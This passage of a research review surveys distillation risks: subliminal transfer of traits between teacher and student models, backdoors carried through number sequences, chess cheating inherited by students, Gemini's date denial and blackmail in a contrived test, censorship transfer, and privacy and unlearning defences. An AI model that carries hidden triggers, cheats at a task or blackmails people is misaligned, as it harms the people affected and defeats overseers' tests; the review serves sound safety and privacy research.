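A model may be able to detect this signal even though a reader can't. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the model most likely to write the numbers in a dataset. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they recovered named the right animal. The method sometimes worked even when the student had learned no preference from the data, and training such students differently could make the preference appear. Training data can therefore carry the signal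 even when the student seems unaffected.

### Is the effect an artifact of how researchers fine-tune?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. LoRA freezes each large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found none under full fine-tuning. If these results held in general, companies that adjust all of a student's weights would have little reason to worry about such transfer.

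Feng disputed this in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (2026). Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, though the best learning rate depends on the rank. With the learning rate adjusted, low ranks worked well. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples but succeeded with far more, up to a million. Adding examples helped more than repeating them, as forty passes over 10,000 sequences produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

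Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still stands: the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training did so 12.9% of the time with an empty one. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the training data could miss a trait that users later encounter.

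### Transfer between different models

By October 2026, the main open question was whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do. In its account, the teacher scrambles a preference into numbers much as a random network would, and only a student with the same structure can recover the preference from them.

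Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models that did not share starting weights. They used small models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, in teacher-student pairs that shared their starting weights, the order of their training data, or neither. They measured the probability that each student gave to the target animal and counted how many students gave it a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

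| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
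| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results were far beyond chance. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, the simplest training method. Blank and colleagues had found that this did not work in larger models. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, LoRA or more elaborate training methods, at least in small models.

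The conflict with Cloud and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the effect between different Pythia models was usually slight. The medians also leave out every student that didn't beat the controls. Cloud and colleagues counted how often students named an animal, and a rise of one or two points in the animal's probability may hardly change that count. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for about 1,000 steps while the student's sampled answers almost never mentioned cats. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed very long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

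The form of the signal also differed between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore a simple statistical association between a preference and certain numbers. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers among answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that larger chat models depend more on the order of the numbers.

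Transfer was more consistent with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. But the signal was less hidden here, because the teacher could still raise the probability of the word "bear" at any position, even though the student's text never mentioned bears. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from them. Between a small Pythia model and a larger one, almost none remained. A developer who filters only the text in soft or on-policy distillation does not remove this signal from the teacher's probabilities.

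A model's ability to pass on a preference also developed separately from its ability to acquire one. Teachers taken from very early in pre-training influenced fully trained students, but fully trained teachers had almost no influence on students taken from very early in pre-training. Testing a teacher with one student therefore doesn't show what the teacher would pass to another.

### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

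A liking for owls is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything more complex can pass between copies of one model in the same way. For the first two tasks in the table, they removed task-related words from the training text. For the other two, they trained the students only on number sequences.

| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
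|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a random network (R²) | Word lists and general answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters | General answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with male names or none |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

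The first task used a small neural network with random weights that turned four input numbers into four outputs. This network couldn't have been in the language model's pre-training data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student did better than the best linear formula on inputs outside those examples, so it had learned part of the pattern, not just a list of answers. That student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. Another student, trained only on the teacher's text, learned to answer with four numbers, but its R² was zero, meaning that its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct outputs.

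The French rule is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only with a certain trigger, so a developer who tested the student without the trigger would see nothing unusual. It is the closest of the four to an arbitrary fact, because nothing connects female names with French. The student applied the rule to 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher hadn't trained on, so it had learned to associate French with female names in general. The backdoor also transferred without the teacher's probabilities, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%.

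In the chess task, the model plays against a program that it can beat only by tampering with the game. The researchers steered the teacher to cheat. Its students, trained only on numbers, won 43.2% of their games, while students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated no more than the original model.

The steering-vector explanation has limits. A vector trained directly on the random-network task matched the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's was 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student.

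Transfer to a different base model failed. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, answered 9.5% of the letter-counting questions correctly after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the task, because direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. This is compatible with the results of Tang and colleagues, who found small changes in the probability of an animal's name. A skill needs many coordinated changes, and a small change in roughly the right direction may not be enough to produce a correct count.

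None of the four tasks tested a memorized fact such as an address. Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments come closer, and in those the student needed the teacher's probabilities for closely related examples. It is unknown whether number sequences could pass on a particular person's phone number. A single fact that the teacher rarely uses seems unlikely to pass this way, because transferring even the simple backdoor took about 90,000 sequences with the teacher's probabilities and millions without them.

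There is less evidence for statistical associations. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. None of these experiments measured a social bias, such as linking a nationality with crime. Such a bias could behave differently because the student may already have it from pre-training, and because ordinary prose offers many more ways to express it than number sequences do.

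### Traits that arose in ordinary development

In all of the experiments above, researchers planted the traits. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied three unintended traits in Gemini. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. In a highly contrived test where it could use compromising information about someone, it often chose blackmail. All three are behavioral traits, though the first may have begun with outdated facts.

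The team considered seven possible reasons why these traits survived when developers filtered the text used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model learns to be an assistant by imitating example answers. Much of this text now comes from earlier models, so the stage is a form of hard distillation. One possible reason was subliminal learning. Another was that mild examples of a trait might escape the filter and lead to stronger ones in the student. The student might also infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant wrote them, and add the missing behavior to match. It might learn that it is Gemini and act on what it learned about Gemini in pre-training. The training questions might lead to odd behavior, or they might not cover some situations. Finally, pre-training might have fixed the trait too firmly for example answers to change it.

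To separate these, they fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from the public training data of another model, Olmo 3, and varied only which model answered them. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. These two traits must therefore have come mainly from the answers, not from the questions or pre-training. Negative emotion, however, fell when the questions changed and depended little on which model answered them.

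The team then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 questions where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were 540 questions where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on just these questions removed the trait, but deleting the questions had almost no effect. One likely reason is that a replacement shows the student how to answer such questions, while after a deletion the student answers them in whatever way fits the other answers it was trained on.

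Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely cause, because the teacher and student had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues later found transfer through plain text between different models, which weakens that argument, though the effect was usually small. A better argument is that students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so the traits didn't simply copy over. The three traits also behaved differently from one another, which makes a single "Gemini personality" a poor explanation. The team couldn't tell whether the traits came from mild examples that the filters missed or from the student's inference about the kind of assistant it should be.

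An independent researcher later repeated part of this work with open models, mostly using teachers and students from different families. Gemma 3 passed its negative emotion to a Qwen student even after an AI judge had removed every answer that showed any trace of it. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers lowered the student's negative emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Removing every mention of Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as negative, so the negativity didn't come simply from imitating what the student had read about Gemma.

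Blackmail transferred less reliably. A Qwen student trained on Gemma 4's answers almost never blackmailed, but a Nemotron student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, deleting the role-play questions did not change the rate, while replacing the answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmailed cut it to 8.7%.

### Political censorship

The replication also covered censorship. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the teacher, a Qwen model, denied documented facts about 44% of the time. The student, a small Llama model, did so about 1% of the time before training and about 35% of the time after training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general questions. Filtering out answers with content sensitive in China barely helped, because the filter found only four to remove. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers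 from another model lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

This test measured whether the student denied facts, not whether it had lost them. It also did not establish what caused the denials. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content in the answers may transmit the censorship. If so, the filter was too narrow, and the effect is less mysterious than the owl result.

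An earlier study, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), found much less transfer. It collected about 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and other companies' models didn't. R1 usually skipped its normal reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China's position, or more rarely refused. The smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 showed only limited censorship. They evidently inherited R1's reasoning ability without most of this behavior.

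Some of R1's censorship may still have transferred. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 that skipped its reasoning and defended China's COVID-19 policy, much as R1 would. But this behavior could have come from the student's own pre-training, since Qwen is also a Chinese model and the replication found considerable censorship in a later Qwen model before any distillation.

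The two censorship results may differ because the students trained on different text. The tests also differed: one looked for R1's stock answers, which are easy to recognize, and the other for false statements inside otherwise normal answers, which are harder to spot. To separate what a student inherited from its existing behavior, researchers would need to train another copy of the same student on the same questions with answers from an uncensored teacher, then apply both tests to each copy.

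## Limiting what passes during distillation

Besides choosing the temperature and the direction of the KL divergence, a developer can delete risky passages before distillation, briefly retrain the teacher before it generates text for the student, train the two models on separate data, or add noise during training. Only noise that satisfies differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, which covers individual records. It also reduces performance the most. In a test on hospital records, even the best private method lost more than a third of the accuracy score.

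### Predicting which passages a student will recite

Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the passages a student would memorize, using only information available before distillation. The classifier used two measurements. The first was the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard tool that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. The second was the teacher's perplexity, which is low when the teacher predicts the text well. Memorized passages had low values on both. On passages held back for testing, the classifier found every memorized one, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorized. Adding measurements from a baseline model didn't improve it.

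The 99.4% figure, called precision, comes from a test with three non-memorized passages for every memorized one. In the full dataset there are about 1,400 for every memorized one, so false alarms become much more common:

- A precision of 99.4% means about 0.006 false alarms for each correct one.
- With three non-memorized passages per memorized one, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the non-memorized passages.
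- The million passages include about 999,300 that the student didn't memorize, and 0.2% of these is about 2,000.
- The precision on the full dataset would therefore be 706 / (706 + 2,000), or about 26%.

Roughly three out of four flagged passages would be false alarms. This hardly matters for automatic deletion, because the flagged passages make up less than 0.3% of the data, but it would be a burden if a person had to check each one. The estimate is rough, since each test included only about 640 non-memorized passages and produced one or two false alarms.

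The classifier did worse on Wikipedia text, where it missed about 3% of the memorized passages. If that test used the same mix of passages, the classifier would also have wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the passages that weren't memorized.

A developer also needs examples of memorized passages to train the classifier, and Borkar and colleagues got theirs from a student that had already been trained. A classifier from another project might not work well, because the most informative measurement varied. Compressed size was by far the most informative for the Pythia models on web pages, but the teacher's perplexity was the most informative on Wikipedia text.

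### Deleting the passages

The researchers then deleted the 706 passages that the student had memorized and distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. The new student memorized none of the deleted passages and only four others.

However, Borkar and colleagues deleted passages they already knew a student had memorized, not passages the classifier had predicted. Deleting the predicted passages would probably work about as well on this text, because the classifier missed no memorized passages in its tests, but they didn't try it. They also tested deletion only with soft distillation. In hard distillation, a teacher that has memorized a deleted passage could still generate it in response to another prompt.

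Compressed size measures repetition, which has little to do with how sensitive a text is. A page that repeats one sentence ten times compresses to little more than the size of one copy, while a phone number usually contains no repetition to remove. Whether the classifier flags a passage with a phone number therefore depends mostly on the surrounding text. A directory whose entries share a layout compresses fairly well, but a personal letter containing one address doesn't. The student is unlikely to recite the letter, but an attacker might still detect that a model was trained on it, because membership inference works best on unusual records.

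Borkar and colleagues don't report what the 706 passages contain, so it is unclear how many are sensitive and how many are harmless, such as legal notices. A developer who wants to keep out personal data would need a separate filter for it.

### Correcting the teacher before it writes

In hard distillation, a developer can also adjust the teacher before it produces the student's training text. Dankers and Raunak tested this with translation models, using a method they called Adaptive-SeqKD. They selected 500,000 sentence pairs for which the teacher was confident and its translation nearly matched the one in the data. They trained the teacher on these pairs for 200 steps, on top of its original 300,000. They then used the teacher to translate the whole training set and trained a new student on those translations.

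Training the teacher on clean examples reduced extractive memorization, in which a student gives the full translation after seeing only part of the sentence, by 24% on average. The result varied widely between language pairs, with a margin of 24 percentage points either way. The effect was clearer for repetitive hallucinations, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase. These fell by 59%, with a margin of 7.5 points, and translation quality hardly changed. When the researchers trained the teacher on random sentences instead, memorization fell by 12% and hallucinations rose by 10%, both with wide margins. Choosing clean examples therefore matters, at least for hallucinations.

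The method takes little compute, but it undoes only part of the increase in memorization that distillation caused. The original students' rate of extractive memorization was 57% above the baselines', and a 24% reduction would still leave it about 20% above. The selection also favors accurate translations, so it would keep a correctly translated sentence even if it contained private information, such as someone's address.

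### Keeping the teacher's and student's data apart

Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing records from the teacher's data if they also appear in the student's, because a student trained on a near-copy of a teacher's record leaks more about that record. Such copies can be common even in a carefully prepared dataset. The researchers removed 5,275 duplicates from the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

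This lowers the risk for the duplicated records but doesn't stop indirect leakage like that in the red parrot experiment. Overlap is also harder to find in text, because two web pages can give the same address without sharing a sentence, and a tool that compares wording would keep both. Separation can be expensive too, because a developer who can't reuse the teacher's training text has to find other text of similar quality.

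Keeping the teacher's and student's training data separate also doesn't protect sensitive records in the student's set. Jagielski and colleagues attacked these records and found that distillation gave them little protection. Even attackers who had no access to the teacher and had to train a substitute could identify up to 1% of the student's training records while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records outside the set, ten times as many as guessing would identify at the same false alarm rate. A developer who has to use sensitive records should therefore give them to the teacher and train the student on other data.

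### What differential privacy guarantees

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, d and d′, that differ by one record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can affect the result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails, and researchers often set it to about one divided by the number of records.

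Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If we ignore δ, examining the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52% when ε is 0.1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.8% when it is 6. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but an ε of 6 guarantees very little protection.

A student that learns only from the outputs of a differentially private teacher is at least as private as the teacher, a result similar to the data processing inequality.

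### A noisy vote among teachers

The best-known way to combine differential privacy with distillation is Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which uses many teachers, each trained on a separate part of the private data. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). *Privacy and machine learning* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018) explains it using an imaginary patient called Jane Smith.

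Suppose a hospital divides its patient files into 251 parts and trains a teacher model on each. Jane's file is in only one part, so it can affect only one teacher. The student submits an unlabeled public case, and each teacher votes "healthy" or "cancer". Without Jane's file, "healthy" wins 126 to 125. With her file, the teacher trained on it changes its vote, and "cancer" wins 126 to 125. If the hospital simply released the winning label, an attacker who knew the other votes could tell whether Jane's file was in the data.

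PATE therefore adds a random number to each count before choosing the winner:

f(x) = the label j with the highest nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ)

Here nⱼ(x) is the number of votes for label j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/γ. Papernot and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so the average size is 20 votes. Suppose the random numbers are −14 for "healthy" and +9 for "cancer". With Jane's file in the data, the counts of 125 and 126 become 111 and 135, and the student receives the answer "cancer". But over many repetitions, "cancer" would win 51.2% of the time with her file and 48.8% without it, so one answer reveals almost nothing about her.

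The noise rarely changes the result when most teachers agree. If the vote were 215 to 36, the noise would reverse the result about once in 2,800 times.

Each vote adds at most 2γ to the total ε, or 0.1 in this case. The student that Papernot and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits used 100 labels, so simple addition gives an ε of 10. A theorem with a tighter bound lowers this to 5.8, and accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed lowers it to 2.04. The student recognized 98% of the digits. A harder task, reading house numbers in photographs, required 1,000 labels and resulted in an ε of 8.19 and an accuracy of 90.7%.

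PATE needs a student partly because ε would grow with every question if the public could query the teachers directly. The hospital also couldn't publish the teachers, because they may have memorized patient files. Instead, it trains the student on the teachers' answers to a fixed number of questions. It can then discard the teachers and publish the student with no further privacy loss. A later version of PATE also gives no answer when too few teachers agree, because close votes cause the most privacy loss.

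The noise can also leak information. Because it makes the answers to a repeated query vary, how often each label wins indicates how close the vote was. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) studied how PATE's answers can reveal the vote counts. The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits the effect of any one record, while the counts depend on all of them.

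PATE works best on tasks with short answers. A language model would need a vote for each token, so the 100 votes that trained the digit student would produce only 100 tokens of text.

### Private distillation for language models

Most private training of language models uses DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. At each step, the developer calculates how each record would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed limit to that limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual record would cause a change of size 8, the developer shrinks that change to 1. The developer then averages the changes and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

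In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared three ways of using DP-SGD to train one-billion-parameter models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using a dataset of 44,778 summaries. They trained one model privately on the summaries, another on synthetic summaries from a larger, privately trained model, and a third by distillation from two larger, privately trained teachers. One teacher wrote synthetic summaries, and the other scored the possible diagnoses.

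The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines the share of correct codes the model found with the share of its codes that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 5–10 hours |
| Private synthetic summaries | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 14–15 hours |
| Distillation from private teachers | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 38–49 hours |
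| Ordinary training, no guarantee | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 3 hours |

Distillation did best at the two weaker privacy levels, but even at an ε of 6 it reached only 63% of the score of ordinary training. At an ε of 2, direct training did best, scoring about half as high as ordinary training. Distillation was at a disadvantage there because its two teachers had to split that ε, leaving each with 1.

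Membership attacks on the private models did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached an AUC of only 0.565 against the model with no protection. Dufour and Duncan also used a single random seed and only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about a sixth of the average length.

A developer can instead apply DP-SGD to the student and use an ordinary public teacher. In *DP-OPD*, Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) did this with on-policy distillation. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 teacher graded text that an 82-million-parameter student wrote from prompts in the private data. At an ε of 2, the student's perplexity on customer reviews was 41.7 (lower is better), compared with 48.1 after private training without a teacher and 44.2 after training on a private teacher's synthetic text. On patent abstracts, its perplexity was 30.6, compared with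 41.8 without a teacher and 32.4 with synthetic text.

The two comparison figures for each dataset come from an earlier study. Khadem and colleagues don't report a student trained without the privacy guarantee, so their results don't show how much the guarantee reduced quality. They found that forward KL gave lower perplexity than reverse KL on the patents (30.6 against 34.3). But forward KL also passes on more of the teacher's facts, which is a problem for a developer who wants to keep them out of the student.

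This approach protects only the student's private text. It assumes that the teacher is public or never saw that text, so it does not protect people whose details the teacher has memorized. Protecting them requires privacy measures before distillation, either in the teacher's training or in the text it learns from.

Private synthetic text may work better than the hospital results suggest. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) considers private fine-tuning the best way to produce it when there is enough private data and computing power, and fewer than 45,000 shortened hospital summaries may not be enough. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) proposes an alternative that protects the embeddings of the private texts, then steers a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly revising a draft, toward text with similar meanings. On two datasets, its output was closer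 to the private text and more useful than the output of DP-SGD fine-tuning. Any student trained only on such text would inherit the privacy guarantee.

Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect whatever the model learned in ordinary pre-training. Google addressed this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) report that the model's ε is at most 2 and that it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It could serve as a differentially private teacher for many student models, though a weak one.

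### Why the guarantee covers records and not facts

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that when a fact appears in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. Ignoring δ, an ε of 2 for one sequence becomes 10 for five sequences together. An attacker who started at even odds on whether those five were in the training data could then, in principle, reach odds of about 22,000 to 1.

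Tests on VaultGemma show the same limit. Google ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found none that the model had memorized. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mix of data without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it completed a hash, a string of characters that looks random and can't be guessed from its first half.

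These results are consistent with the guarantee, which didn't cover repeated text. Diwan and colleagues didn't have VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check how often each passage appeared in it. Gemma 2 2B is also about twice as large as VaultGemma, which could explain some of the difference between the two models.

A developer can strengthen the protection by treating all of one person's text as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend this when it is clear which user each text came from. The hospital study protected each summary separately, although some hospital stays produced more than one. Grouping text by author requires more noise for the same ε, and it doesn't help someone whose address appears on pages that many other people wrote.

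The guarantee does not cover dangerous skills, because differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general patterns. Papernot and Goodfellow want a medical model to learn that smokers are more likely to have heart disease, but not that Jane Smith has it. A model learns a dangerous technique in the same way if hundreds of documents describe it, because removing any one of them would make little difference. In PATE, such knowledge passes with the least privacy loss, because nearly all the teachers would give the same answer. A social bias that runs through all the data passes just as easily.

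Hidden traits can also come from the teacher's general behavior rather than from any single record. The noise in DP-SGD might weaken these traits by accident, but none of these studies measured that. When the teacher is public and only the student's text is private, as in Khadem and colleagues' method, the privacy guarantee does not limit which traits the student acquires from the teacher.

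## Removing knowledge from the teacher and from students already trained

Developers sometimes discover only after training that a model has learned something it shouldn't have. If they haven't distilled the model yet, they can remove the knowledge from it first. In small experiments, removing unwanted abilities from a teacher and then distilling it into a new student eliminated those abilities far more thoroughly than the first step alone. Correcting the teacher doesn't change students that have already been trained. Removing the knowledge exactly then requires retraining every student, unless the developer planned for deletion before training either model.

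### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, using much less compute than training a new one. Most methods need a forget set of examples of the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of examples of what the model should keep. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Maximum-entropy unlearning trains it to assign equal probability to every token on forget-set text. Representation misdirection, or RMU, scrambles the model's activations on such text.

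These methods can make a model behave as if it lacked the removed knowledge, but a little further training on related text often brings that knowledge back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more precise unlearning would solve this. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. An unlearning method that works on a model's outputs can't do better than that. Yet when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

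*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by a member of the team, offers an explanation. Training produces weights that serve many abilities at once, so a network doesn't keep each ability in a separate place. Unlearning mostly cuts the link between those weights and the output, and further training only has to restore the link. The essay conjectures from the failure of existing methods that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be impossible in ordinary networks. It suggests designing models for removal instead. Gradient routing, for example, confines a topic to a small set of parameters during training so that developers can delete them later, though they would have to choose the topic before training.

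Hidden knowledge can also resurface without any retraining. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out that most unlearning tests check only a model's most probable answer. They sampled many answers to each question and scored the most revealing one. For almost all the methods they tested, leakage rose sharply with the number of samples.

One of their examples shows why such tests need a baseline. They asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be the 666. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers at first, but each produced the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. So did a model retrained without the article, presumably by guessing. To reduce leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose repeatedly sampling the model during unlearning and adding its most revealing answers to the forget set. On a benchmark of invented facts, this brought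 leakage close to zero even with 128 samples.

### Distilling a cleaned teacher into a fresh student

Lee and colleagues had also trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. They reasoned that an ordinary unlearned model might work as the teacher too, and tested this in three steps:

1. They applied one of the three unlearning methods to the original model.
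2. They distilled the result into a student with the same design but random weights, using forward KL and the original training text.
3. They trained the student on the removed subject and measured how quickly it learned.

The training text still included Korean, but the teacher's predictions for it were no longer useful. Maximum-entropy unlearning had raised the teacher's prediction error on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the error of about 12.5 that would result from giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

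In the arithmetic test, a model with 300 million parameters was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Maximum-entropy unlearning cut its accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but also lowered its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

In both tests, the students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. But the result depended on the quality of the unlearning. RMU left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 7% on the unwanted ones, and that teacher's student relearned the unwanted operations faster than the other students did.

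A student that relearns slowly can still acquire the ability. In the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers notes that even the arithmetic oracle, a model that had never seen the material, reached about 50% accuracy under their strongest attack. The method leaves an attacker in roughly the same position as they would be with such a model.

### Adding noise instead of starting afresh

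Training a student from random weights took as many steps as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. Each weight becomes

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.22. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the damaged copy recovers 95% of its performance on the retain set.

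More damage made relearning slower, but recovery took more compute. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires deciding whether to keep each example.

The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also requires running the teacher. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the compute for each step when the two models are the same size, so the true saving is smaller and could disappear. A critic in the online discussion called the results underwhelming because getting even half the robustness of retraining took about 30% of its compute. The researchers replied that companies probably have faster distillation methods, and that a company already planning to distill would need little extra compute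 to unlearn first. The critic conceded that a weak version of UNDO that uses little compute could be a useful trial before a compute-intensive distillation run.

UNDO has done less well on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B with benchmark questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in every configuration. But with α at only 0.25, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. With α at 0.6, the score was 25%, no better than guessing among four options. The researchers attribute these results to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in Gemma's original training. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full-length repair would work on a model of this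 size.

### When the student can still inherit the knowledge

The method works because the student receives the teacher's outputs and none of its weights. That protection is lost if the student's own starting weights already contain the knowledge. The bilingual model that matched the oracle started this way, and it relearned Korean quickly. Many developers start from an existing pre-trained model to save money, and a clean teacher can't be relied on to remove what that model already learned. Cutting down a large model to make the student's starting weights would raise the same problem.

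The Bitter Lessons essay also suggests that distilling into a fresh student could avoid passing on hidden traits, such as deceptive goals, because subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. That last claim is too strong, since Tang and colleagues later found weak transfer between small models with different starting weights. Fresh weights probably reduce the risk from hidden traits but don't eliminate it.

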